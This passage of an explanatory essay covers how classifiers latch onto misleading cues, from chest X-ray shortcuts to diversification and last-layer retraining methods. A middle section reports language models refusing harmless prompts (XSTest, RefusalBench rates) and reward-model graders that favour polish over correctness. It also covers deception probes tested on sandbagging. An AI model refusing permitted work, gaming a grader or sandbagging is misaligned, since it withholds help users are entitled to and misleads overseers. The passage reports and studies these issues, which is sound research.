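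A more direct approach is to delete the cue from the model's internal signals. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, this seriously hurt performance only when the cue was necessary. They trained a linear classifier to detect the cue, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated the process. After about 300 rounds, the overlap was hard to detect, and accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment had fallen sharply. A necessary feature combines with others to determine the label, so deleting it also destroys those combinations.

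This also explains why a misleading cue can be easier to detect inside a model after training on balanced data. In one artificial task, the label depended on whether the first two of ten symbols matched, and the symbol "2" was irrelevant. In another, a "2" reversed the label. As the researchers weakened the correlation between "2" and the label, the symbol became harder to detect in networks trained on the first task but stayed easy to detect in those trained on the second. Finding "not" in a language model's internal signals is therefore no evidence that the model treats "not" as conclusive, since a model that correctly interprets "not good" also has to represent "not".

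### Guarantees and combined scores

The abductive explanations introduced earlier are minimal sets of features whose values guarantee an output whatever values the other features take. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) distinguishes this kind of guarantee from weaker ones. When the features in a set $S$ keep their input values and the rest take values $z$, the set can be sufficient for one fixed baseline $z$, with high probability when $z$ is drawn from some distribution, or for every $z$ within a permitted range.

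These versions can give different results even for a correct detector that requires both features of a square. The right angle is sufficient if the baseline has equal sides, but not if its sides are unequal. If $z$ comes from figures with a right angle in the first collection, the answer stays "square" 95% of the time, and in the trimmed collection it always does. Only a worst-case test whose range includes oblongs is certain to find the counterexample.

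The method in that paper trains a network to output a small set of features as an explanation alongside its answer. A term in the loss pushes the network's prediction from those features towards its prediction from the whole input. In the worst-case version, training searches for the most damaging changes within a set distance, so figures beyond that distance remain untested. In the probabilistic version, if the training data are correlated, a network could satisfy the loss term using only one feature of a class that requires two.

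In *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) scored both the necessity and the sufficiency of features in classifiers that predict whether an oil or gas prospect will succeed. The features were experts' ratings of seismic signs at more than 200 drilled sites. The two scores correspond to the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency (PN and PS), with the model's answer in place of the true label. To measure sufficiency, they copied a feature's value from a reference case into cases where the model gave a different answer, and counted how often the answer changed to match the reference case. They compared these scores with the rankings from LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for rating how much each feature contributed to a prediction. In some cases, features that LIME or SHAP ranked higher came lower on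 necessity or sufficiency.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, score whole regions of inputs, such as "all figures with a right angle". For a region $R$ of inputs and a set $T$ of outputs, their estimate amounts to

$$P\big(f(X) \in T \mid X \in R\big) \times P\big(f(X) \notin T \mid X \notin R\big)$$

The first factor measures sufficiency and the second measures necessity. The method searches for the regions where their product is highest and can restrict the description to a few features. But it draws the inputs inside and outside the region from the data, so its results reflect any correlations there. The table shows the results of applying both methods to the right angle in the trimmed collection, with the squares as the starting cases for necessity and the other 475 figures as the starting cases for sufficiency.

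| Score for the right angle | Detector that requires both features | Detector that uses the right angle alone |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity, changing one feature | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficiency, changing one feature | 0 | 1 |
| Regional score | 1 | 1 |

Only the test in the second row separates the two detectors, because only it gives a right angle to figures with unequal sides. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that anyone can change one feature without affecting the others. That is easy in a table of ratings, but for a photograph or a sentence, someone has to make the new input. The two results for word overlap differ so much because the test writers and the MNLI data supplied different inputs.

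## Failures observed when the data change

Once a classifier is in use, nobody selects its inputs to suit a test. A cue that is sufficient for the model but not for the class can then fail in three ways:

1. The cue appears without the class, and the classifier gives a false positive.
2. The class appears without the cue, and the classifier misses it.
3. The contrast class changes, so that the inputs to be told apart all have the cue or all lack it. The cue then no longer separates them.

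Blue ink could fail in any of these ways. In the first collection, it marked 96% of the squares and 4% of the other figures. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC) that a detector checking only the ink would have after each change. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random member of the class above a random input outside it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a share $s$ of the class and a share $f$ of the other inputs have the cue, a detector that uses only the cue has an AUC of $(1+s-f)/2$.

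| Collection | Squares in blue | Other figures in blue | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 96% | 4% | 0.96 |
| Cue often appears without the class | 96% | 50% | 0.73 |
| Class often appears without the cue | 50% | 4% | 0.73 |
| New contrast class, all drawn in blue like the squares | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

Treating a right angle as proof of a square cannot cause a classifier to miss squares, because every square has right angles. A classifier that misses many members of a class may therefore be relying on a cue that some members lack, or it may just be bad at detecting the class.

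### Pneumonia, COVID-19 and the source of the image

The best-known medical cases date from 2018 to 2020 and concern image networks now several generations old. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives each network's AUC for pneumonia on images that were not used to train it.

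| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The AUC of the network trained on both sources fell from 0.931 on the pooled images to 0.815 in Indiana, but it was also below 0.931 within each source. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image is enough for an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled set. In Indiana, this difference between sources no longer helped to separate patients with pneumonia from the rest, which is a failure of the third kind. The pooled AUC was misleading, since the network did about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai.

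Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both sources, the network scored 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the Indiana scores are imprecise. But the experiment changed only how well the source predicted the disease, so it is much stronger evidence than a simple comparison between hospitals.

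A separate network identified the source of NIH and Mount Sinai images more than 99.9% of the time. The metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right were an obvious clue, but covering them would not have hidden the source. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were enough on their own to identify it.

Zech and colleagues also note that a diagnosis of pneumonia requires both a positive X-ray and suitable symptoms. A network trained only on X-rays receives no information about symptoms.

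During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers took all their COVID-19 training images from one collection and all their other images from a different one, so the source predicted the label perfectly. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicted the label as well as the disease itself did, just as either feature does for the trimmed squares. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive images were 408 X-rays from 262 patients, gathered from publications and websites, and their negative images came from the NIH collection. On a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

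Some of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but may have had no visible signs of disease, which might explain why the networks failed. However, performance still fell when the researchers counted as positive only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

The researchers then exchanged the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image, which pushes it towards a false positive, and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image, which pushes it towards a missed case. Exchanging random patches of the same size had far less effect. However, both figures come from a single pair of images. Maps of the most influential regions also sometimes highlighted the lungs, so the networks may have learned something about the disease as well.

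A simpler fault of the third kind was common in the same period. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most published studies took their COVID-negative images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were older. A network could do well on such data by recognizing adults, which would not help with diagnosis on an adult ward. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* cites a later systematic review that found the COVID-19 imaging models unfit for clinical use because of flawed methods and biases.

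### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

An untreated collapsed lung (pneumothorax) can be fatal. Doctors usually treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, so he labelled the test images by whether a drain was visible. The network's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

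This is a failure of the second kind, and it affects the patients who most need a diagnosis. It didn't show in the overall AUC of 0.87 because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain. The gap alone doesn't prove that the network relied on drains, since Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought that images with drains also had more reliable labels. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence. Its networks gave a higher probability of a collapsed lung when a drain was visible, whether or not the patient had the condition. A drain can therefore also cause false positives in patients whose lung has already recovered.

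Newer models show the same pattern, though the evidence is harder to interpret. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained to match X-rays with written reports. These models can classify an image by comparing it with a short description of each disease. Five of the six detected collapsed lungs better in images with drains than in images without them, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, showed no such advantage, but this isn't evidence of robustness because it detected collapsed lungs no better than chance in another dataset.

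Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained a new output layer for one of those six models and found a much smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. But they also divided the patients without a collapsed lung by whether they had a drain, so according to the labels, everyone in the first group had a drain and nobody in the second did. A classifier that used only drains would have an AUC of 0.5 in both groups and show no gap, so a small gap is weak evidence that the model ignores drains.

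The drain labels were unreliable too. A network had produced the labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images the researchers inspected.

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, looked for false positives by adding the cue and keeping the rest of the image. They used an image generator to add one disease to a normal X-ray, then measured how four existing classifiers' predictions for other diseases changed. In all four, added diseases changed predictions they should not have affected. For example, adding a lung mass raised one classifier's predictions for every other condition in the test. Part of that rise may be correct, because the generator often enlarged the heart too, in 35% to 50% of the images for most of the other diseases.

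### From a fall in performance to a cue

One of the most popular examples of a misleading cue probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network worked on photographs held back from training but failed when the Army tried it. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

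*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the tank story that go back to the early 1990s but finds no original source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the army, the number of photographs and the cue, which may be clouds, shadows, the time of day or an accident in developing the film. The story probably began with a talk in the early 1960s. After the talk, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested that the speaker's network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. When he recalled this in 2013, he did not say that anyone had confirmed it. The researchers who may have given the talk had already considered processing their pictures in a way that would remove differences in overall brightness.

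A fall in performance doesn't identify the cue responsible, so a reasonable guess about the cue can turn into accepted fact as people repeat it, as happened in that story. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* describes an attempt to remove the known cues. The researchers avoided mixing children and adults, used better image files and cropped each picture to the lungs. Their networks still learned to use differences between the image sources. The cause might have been the patients' posture, the severity of their illness or a particular X-ray machine in the COVID-19 ward, but the researchers could not tell which.

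Several faults can occur together. In the pneumonia study, the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted an image as positive even when a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, while the NIH and Indiana labels were stricter. Some of the difference between hospitals may therefore come from different definitions of a positive case.

A classifier may miss a whole class without relying on any identifiable cue. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five models that accept images and text whether an X-ray showed a particular disease. On 432 images of collapsed lungs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B answered "no" every time. MedGemma-4B detected 38% of the same cases and Lingshu-7B 67%. Qwen still detected none when the researchers reworded the question or used full-resolution images.

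Reliance on drains doesn't explain this result. When the researchers asked Qwen about drains in 150 of these images, it reported a drain in 53% of them, so a drain was not enough for the model to diagnose a collapsed lung. A linear classifier could detect the condition from the model's internal signals, so some of the relevant information was present but did not determine the answer.

A classifier that performs well at a new hospital may still rely on a misleading cue, because the cue may be present there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals almost as well as at the original ones. If COVID-19 rates differ between men and women in both places, a network could use sex as a cue without performing worse. Testing groups of patients separately may not expose the problem either. *Revealing Hidden Failure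 Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that such checks depend on recorded attributes and so miss image properties that nobody recorded.

Published failures are a selected sample, since a classifier that ignores chest drains makes a less interesting paper than one that depends on them. In one well-known example, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier, which told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice. Zech and colleagues found a significant fall in performance in only three of their five comparisons between hospitals. The published cases establish that these failures happen and explain some of them, but they don't show how common such failures are among classifiers in general.

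### Refusals, graders and deception probes

A language model acts as a classifier when it decides whether to answer a request or refuse it as harmful. Alarming words are a predictive cue for harm, but they also appear in harmless requests. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 harmless prompts of this kind, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process, and 200 harmful prompts for comparison. Refusing to answer the Python question is a false positive, because the question contains the cue but is harmless.

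Current models' refusal rates vary widely. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on prompts about biological research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused prompts in the harmless category 91.7% of the time, and 83% to 100% of the time under four other framings. On the full set, which also includes borderline prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6% of the time, while DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro refused less than 1% of the time. One of the other framings raised Nova Pro's rate to 86.7%.

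The refusal rate for harmless prompts comes from only 12 biology prompts, each tried five times. A developer may have decided to accept many unnecessary refusals in biology, so a high rate doesn't show that particular words trigger them. A refusal rate near zero on the full set isn't clearly a success either, because some of its prompts are not harmless.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tests the effect of wording more directly, by replacing words in the prompts. After the replacements, Qwen3.5 models of five sizes stopped refusing some requests, including harmful ones. The harmful cases are failures of the second kind, since the request still belonged to the class but the cue was gone. The share of harmful answers hardly rose, however, so the practical effect was limited.

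Models that grade other models' answers can make all three kinds of mistake. Developers train a reward model on human judgements of which answers are better, then use its scores to train a language model. Good answers are often long, confident and neatly formatted, so a grader may learn to reward those qualities wherever they occur. It then overrates a polished wrong answer and underrates a terse correct one. Training a language model to raise its scores from the grader also changes the contrast class, because polish no longer helps to separate good answers from bad ones once nearly all of them are polished.

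A grader's instructions can introduce a similar weakness. The instructions in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) define a refusal by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that", but a model could withhold the useful part of an answer without using one. The instructions also include a five-point scale that covers partial and hedged answers, which should catch some of these cases.

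Researchers train deception probes to detect lying from a language model's internal signals. The honest and dishonest examples in the training data often differ in other ways, such as the instructions that produced them. Lying was also among the weakest features in the informal experiment on feature strength, so a probe could easily learn one of the other differences instead. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that probes for a concept often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but are not necessary for it.

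Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that probes flagged some honest answers as deceptive. The instructions used to produce the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. The researchers also argue that deception comes in several kinds. A single general probe improved AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108, although they chose those probes after seeing the results. If they are right, the kinds of deception are like alternative conditions, and a probe trained on one will miss others.

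*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight published probes on conversations in which a model plays a character who holds false beliefs. The probes differ most in their training data. A probe trained on plain factual statements, without chat formatting, could have trouble with chats.

Removing the accidental features afterwards is difficult. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes probes trained on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The researchers looked for a smaller part of the model's signals that worked in all these settings. They did not find it by ranking the possible directions by their usefulness, either in the training data or in the new data.

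### Larger models and broader training

Larger and more broadly trained models probably suffer less from misleading cues. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that a trick such as measuring brightness is unlikely to work across a thousand classes of photographs from many places. Developers also routinely vary the brightness, position and colour of training images, which makes such tricks less useful. In HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap, RoBERTa-large made about half as many errors as the smaller BERT-base on pairs in which the first sentence does not entail the second.

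Some of the medical results support this view. In Kale and Bajwa's tests, the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma detected 38% of collapsed lungs and the 27-billion-parameter version detected 57%. Zech and colleagues trained one network on data from two sources and two others on a single source each. In Indiana, the network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.815, against 0.725 and 0.756 for the others, even though pooling the data had given it a new shortcut. That advantage is uncertain because Indiana had so few cases of pneumonia.

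Other results show little or no benefit. Increasing Qwen2.5-VL from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters raised its detection rate for collapsed lungs only from 0% to 4.4%. Kale and Bajwa used a compressed version of the larger model, but it detected other diseases normally. Medical training did not reliably help either. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu are both versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with further medical training, but one detected no collapsed lungs under the standard prompt and the other detected two thirds.

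DeGrave and colleagues replaced their main network with simpler ones, but performance still fell. Janizek, one of the researchers, says in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that the choice of architecture made little difference, whereas changing the data made a large one. Cooke and colleagues found that a classifier trained on several collections of X-rays reacted more strongly to irrelevant diseases than a similar one trained only on NIH images. However, Ark+, a general-purpose model for chest X-rays, reacted least strongly.

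The effect of model size on the refusal results depends on the prompts. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, replacing words removed fewer refusals in the larger models on one set of harmful prompts. On the harmful prompts from XSTest, the effect of replacing words was at least as large in the largest model as in the smallest.

An apparent effect of model size can also come from the training data. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The probes failed when the style of the text changed, and at first they seemed to do worse in larger models. Probes trained on several styles reached an average AUC of about 0.98 on unseen styles, at both 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. The wider range of styles helped because style no longer predicted deception. In Zech and colleagues' study, images from a second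 hospital also added variety, but that hospital's pneumonia rate was so different that the source of an image became a useful cue for predicting pneumonia.

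## Attempts to make training find more than one condition

Besides varying the style or source of the training data, researchers have tried to change the training itself. Their methods also serve as experiments. If a classifier starts to use a second feature after one change, that change supplied something ordinary training lacked, which might be information about the feature, a reason to learn it, or more weight on it if the network had already learned it.

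### Training classifiers to disagree

Ordinary training on the trimmed squares produces one of four rules that fit. An alternative is to train several classifiers that all fit the labelled drawings but give different answers on unlabelled ones, then choose between them. The unlabelled collection has to include some disagreement cases, such as oblongs and rhombuses, but nobody has to identify them.

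Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this with a single network that has several output layers, or "heads". Their method, DivDis, minimizes

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat{y}_i;\hat{y}_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The first term is each head's cross-entropy loss on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which is zero when knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. The third keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, so that a head cannot differ from the others by putting every unlabelled input in one class. Lee and colleagues aim for independent answers because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would still depend on the same feature.

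Someone then labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. The standard version uses two heads and 16 labels.

In one test, the researchers removed every Waterbirds training image in which the bird and the background disagreed. DivDis still classified 82.4% of the lowest-scoring group correctly, compared with 34.8% for an ensemble of two separately trained networks. Using labels to pick the better of those two networks raised the figure only to 36.0%, so most of DivDis's gain came from its training. On images that joined a digit to a photograph of a car or truck, DivDis scored over 75% where other methods scored 50%, and one label was enough to identify the better head.

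Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models one after another. The first trains as usual. The second fits the same labels but incurs a penalty on each unlabelled input,

$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to the same class. If the first model gives an oblong a 98% probability of being a square, the penalty is 3.2 when the second model gives 98% too, and 0.04 when it gives 2%. The paper proves that if colour and shape predict the label equally well, the first model uses only colour, and the unlabelled data contain the missing combinations in equal numbers, then the second model will use only shape.

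The table gives the percentage accuracy of this method, D-BAT, using the better of its two models. In the first two rows, the digit predicts the label in training but not in the test.

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images from the test distribution | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, joined to a digit | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Cars and trucks, joined to a digit | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
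| Camelyon17 tissue slides | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |

In the joined images, one feature determines the correct label, but a square is defined by two, and for such a class these methods favour the wrong rules. Suppose the unlabelled collection contains squares, oblongs, rhombuses and other figures in equal numbers. The outputs of rule "A" (right angle) and rule "B" (equal sides) are then independent, so their mutual information is zero. The mutual information is 0.31 bits between "A" and "A and B", and 0.12 bits between "A and B" and "A or B". DivDis with two heads would therefore favour "A" and "B", the pair with the least mutual information. If D-BAT's first model has learned "A", its second model has to reject oblongs and accept rhombuses, which again gives "B".

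The two wrong rules can still be useful together, since a detector that accepts a figure only when both rules accept it applies "A and B". If someone labels a few oblongs and rhombuses "not a square", each rule gets half of them wrong, which suggests that neither is complete. But a person has to notice this and combine the rules, because the selection step only picks one of them.

### Different parts of the input

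Classifiers can also differ in which parts of the input affect them. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) penalizes pairs of classifiers during training when their input gradients point in similar directions. Input gradients measure how much the top score changes when each part of the input changes slightly.

They tested the method on collages of four tiles showing a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. All four tiles predict the label in training, but only one does in each test set. An ordinary small network classifies nearly all the test collages correctly when that tile is the handwritten digit, and about half when it is one of the others.

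The gradient penalty alone needed many models, because a lot of them satisfied it by relying on different single pixels. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) therefore added a second penalty in *Predicting is not Understanding*. They used unlabelled images to learn how natural pictures vary, and penalized sensitivity to any other kind of change. The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each tile, averaged over the four tiles.

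| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.5% |
| Gradient penalty alone, 128 models | 79.2% |
| Both penalties, 8 models | 76.2% |
| The same, after further training of each model on the pixels it used most | 84.8% |
| Training on data in which only the tested tile is informative | 85.5% |

Spectral decoupling, the penalty on large outputs, also averaged 62.5%, so limiting the margin did not make the network use another tile.

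The researchers then merged pairs of models by training a new model on the pixels that either had used. On the collages, each merged model still specialized in one tile. The method found the four alternative ways to predict the label that the data contained, but did nothing to make a model require two tiles at once.

For the linear detector of squares, the gradient is the pair of weights. "A", with weights of 10 and 0, and "B", with weights of 0 and 10, incur no penalty because their gradients are at right angles. When "A and B" and "A or B" both have weights of 8 and 8, they differ only in the constant, so their gradients are parallel and the penalty is highest. A pair that includes the correct rule can therefore look less diverse than a pair of incomplete rules.

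### Concept extrapolation

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, at Aligned AI, applied a similar idea to the story of the neural network that detected sunny days instead of tanks. They trained an image classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. It separated the training pictures perfectly but confused tanks with bright scenes in a less biased, unlabelled collection.

Their algorithm then proposed a second explanation of the labels and a classifier based on it. They displayed the unlabelled pictures on which the two classifiers disagreed most. A person could see from the two most extreme pictures that the second explanation was the intended one, and the new classifier separated tanks from forests in the displayed pictures.

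The demonstration shows rankings of about 30 pictures but gives no accuracy figures. It doesn't describe the algorithm, and refers readers to earlier posts and a forthcoming paper. Readers therefore can't tell from it how often the algorithm finds the intended feature, or how the algorithm's method of producing a second explanation compares with DivDis or D-BAT.

*CoinRun* (2023) suggests that an algorithm called ACE could lead to a full solution to goal misgeneralisation, where a trained system pursues something that merely accompanied its intended goal in training. However, its evidence is generalisation in a single test environment, which the paper calls "a good start".

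### Why someone still has to choose

All of these classifiers fit the labelled data, so the data cannot be used to choose among them. Choosing one requires either new labels for cases where they disagree or a person who understands the task and can check, for example, whether a head responds to the digit or to the vehicle.

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* presents training a collection of diverse classifiers as a way to postpone the need for extra information. Many earlier methods require that information for every training example, whereas a collection requires it only when choosing the final classifier, and a few labels may then be enough.

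A classifier chosen for one site may not be the best choice for another. On Camelyon17, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad found that the classifier that did best on slides from one new hospital was usually not the best on slides from another. Ranking the classifiers on a labeled 1% of the second hospital's slides, fewer than a thousand, gave almost the same order as ranking them on the full set. The accuracies they published apply only if someone picks the best classifier.

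Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) made the same assumption when they tested DivDis and D-BAT in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, and still found large failures. They varied the share of unlabelled examples in which the misleading cue pointed to the correct label. D-BAT did best when this share was zero, and DivDis when it was one half. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the share moved away from a method's best value.

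The penalties explain this result. D-BAT pushes its second model to contradict the first on every unlabelled example, which is correct only if the first model is always wrong there. DivDis pushes for answers that are independent of the first model's, which is correct if the misleading cue is right half the time. Someone who doesn't know the misleading cue cannot easily check which method suits the unlabelled data.

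The choice of network mattered too. Using the second-best architecture or pretraining method instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Without changing the labelled data, Benoit and colleagues could choose unlabelled data that made a simple fully connected network generalize and left a ResNet18 at chance, or the reverse. Training more than two classifiers brought no meaningful improvement. The requirement to disagree rules out the first classifier's solution, but the network's inductive biases still determine which solution training finds next.

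Pagliardini and colleagues describe another way the second model can fail. If the unlabelled images differ from the labelled ones in some obvious way, the model can learn that difference and change its answers only where it appears. For example, if only the unlabelled drawings were on yellow paper, a detector of squares could learn "right angle, unless the paper is yellow" and satisfy the penalty without learning anything about sides.

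### Retraining the last layer

A network might also neglect a feature in its output after learning to detect it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with a short procedure:

1. Train a network on all the data in the usual way.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns the internal signals into class scores, and keep everything else fixed.
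3. Train a new last layer on a small dataset that contains every combination of class and misleading cue in equal numbers.

The new layer can only reweight signals that the network already produces. The table gives the percentage accuracy before and after the procedure.

| Dataset and misleading cue | Lowest-scoring group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
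| CelebA hair colour, gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MNLI sentence pairs, negation words | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments, mentions of certain groups | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

The gain was smallest on MNLI, possibly because the correct answer often depends on negation, so a classifier cannot just learn to ignore it.

In a further experiment, researchers trained a network only on Waterbirds images in which bird and background agreed. On ordinary test images, it classified 38.4% of its lowest-scoring group correctly. When the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it classified 94% correctly, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on birds without backgrounds. The scores for a complete image were also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This fits the account of added evidence, in which the network recognizes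 the bird but the background outweighs it.

Those networks had already trained on ImageNet and may have learned about birds there. The researchers therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, the networks misclassified every image in the lowest-scoring group. Yet a linear classifier trained on their internal signals could accurately tell 7s from 9s and coats from dresses in the bottom half. It could tell cars from trucks accurately only if the digit had not matched the label in 1% or 5% of the training images.

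This result need not contradict Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignored complex features completely, because their test measured whether changing the photograph changed the output. A linear classifier measures whether the internal signals still carry information about the photograph, which they can do even when the output does not depend on it. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the feature is usually recoverable if the shortcut is sometimes wrong in training, or if the feature is not too much harder to learn than the shortcut. They accept that networks suppress some features internally, as Hermann and Lampinen found.

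A feature that can be read from a trained network wasn't necessarily learned in training, since a network with random weights also passes on much of its input. A fuller test would try to read the neglected feature from the same network before and after training, and from a network trained without the shortcut. If training improved the readout only when the shortcut was absent, the shortcut had prevented the network from learning the feature. If training improved it equally in both cases, the problem was only in the last layer. Du's joined images suggest a result in between, because retraining the last layer recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

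Experiments on texture and shape also show a partial recovery. When an image's texture pointed to one class and its shape to another, an ordinary ResNet-50 followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can help the lowest-scoring group but leaves the model susceptible to misleading cues.

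Retraining the last layer can produce a joint requirement, unlike the search for diverse classifiers. Suppose a network's earlier layers have separate signals for right angles and equal sides. Retraining its last layer on a balanced set of labelled squares, oblongs, rhombuses and other figures gives a classifier that requires both, because the set includes figures with only one of the two properties. Lee and colleagues found that DivDis needs fewer labels when the shortcut predicts the label perfectly in training. With four labelled examples from the new data, it beat last-layer retraining with 128, though DivDis also had a large set of unlabelled images from the new data.

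### Edited examples and contrast sets

In Winston's 1970 work, a teacher corrected a program by showing it near misses. The modern equivalent is to edit existing examples. In 2019, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked people to reverse the verdict of film reviews while changing as little as possible. Classifiers trained on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, and vice versa, while classifiers trained on both did well on both. Contrast sets use similar edits for testing. Someone who knows the task makes small changes to a test example, usually changing its label, and checks whether the classifier's answers change accordingly.

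A few edited drawings can determine the rule for squares. An oblong and a rhombus, both labelled "not a square", show that neither right angles nor equal sides are enough alone, which leaves only the rule that requires both.

Adding a few drawings also has a large effect on training. The detector with weights of 6 and 4 and a constant of −5, which fits the trimmed collection, gives an oblong a score of 1 and a rhombus −1. Adding ten of each gives the oblongs a combined pull of 7.3 and the rhombuses 2.7. The 500 squares have a combined pull of only 3.3, because the detector already classifies them confidently. The first step therefore lowers the constant and the weight on right angles, and slightly raises the weight on equal sides. In the long run the detector approaches the maximum-margin solution, which requires both features.

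Edits that leave the label unchanged are useful too. Suppose that every square in the collection is also in blue ink and no other figure is, so that 64 rules fit. Three more drawings are enough to find the right one, provided that the rule is a plain list of requirements:

| Edited drawing | Label | What it establishes |
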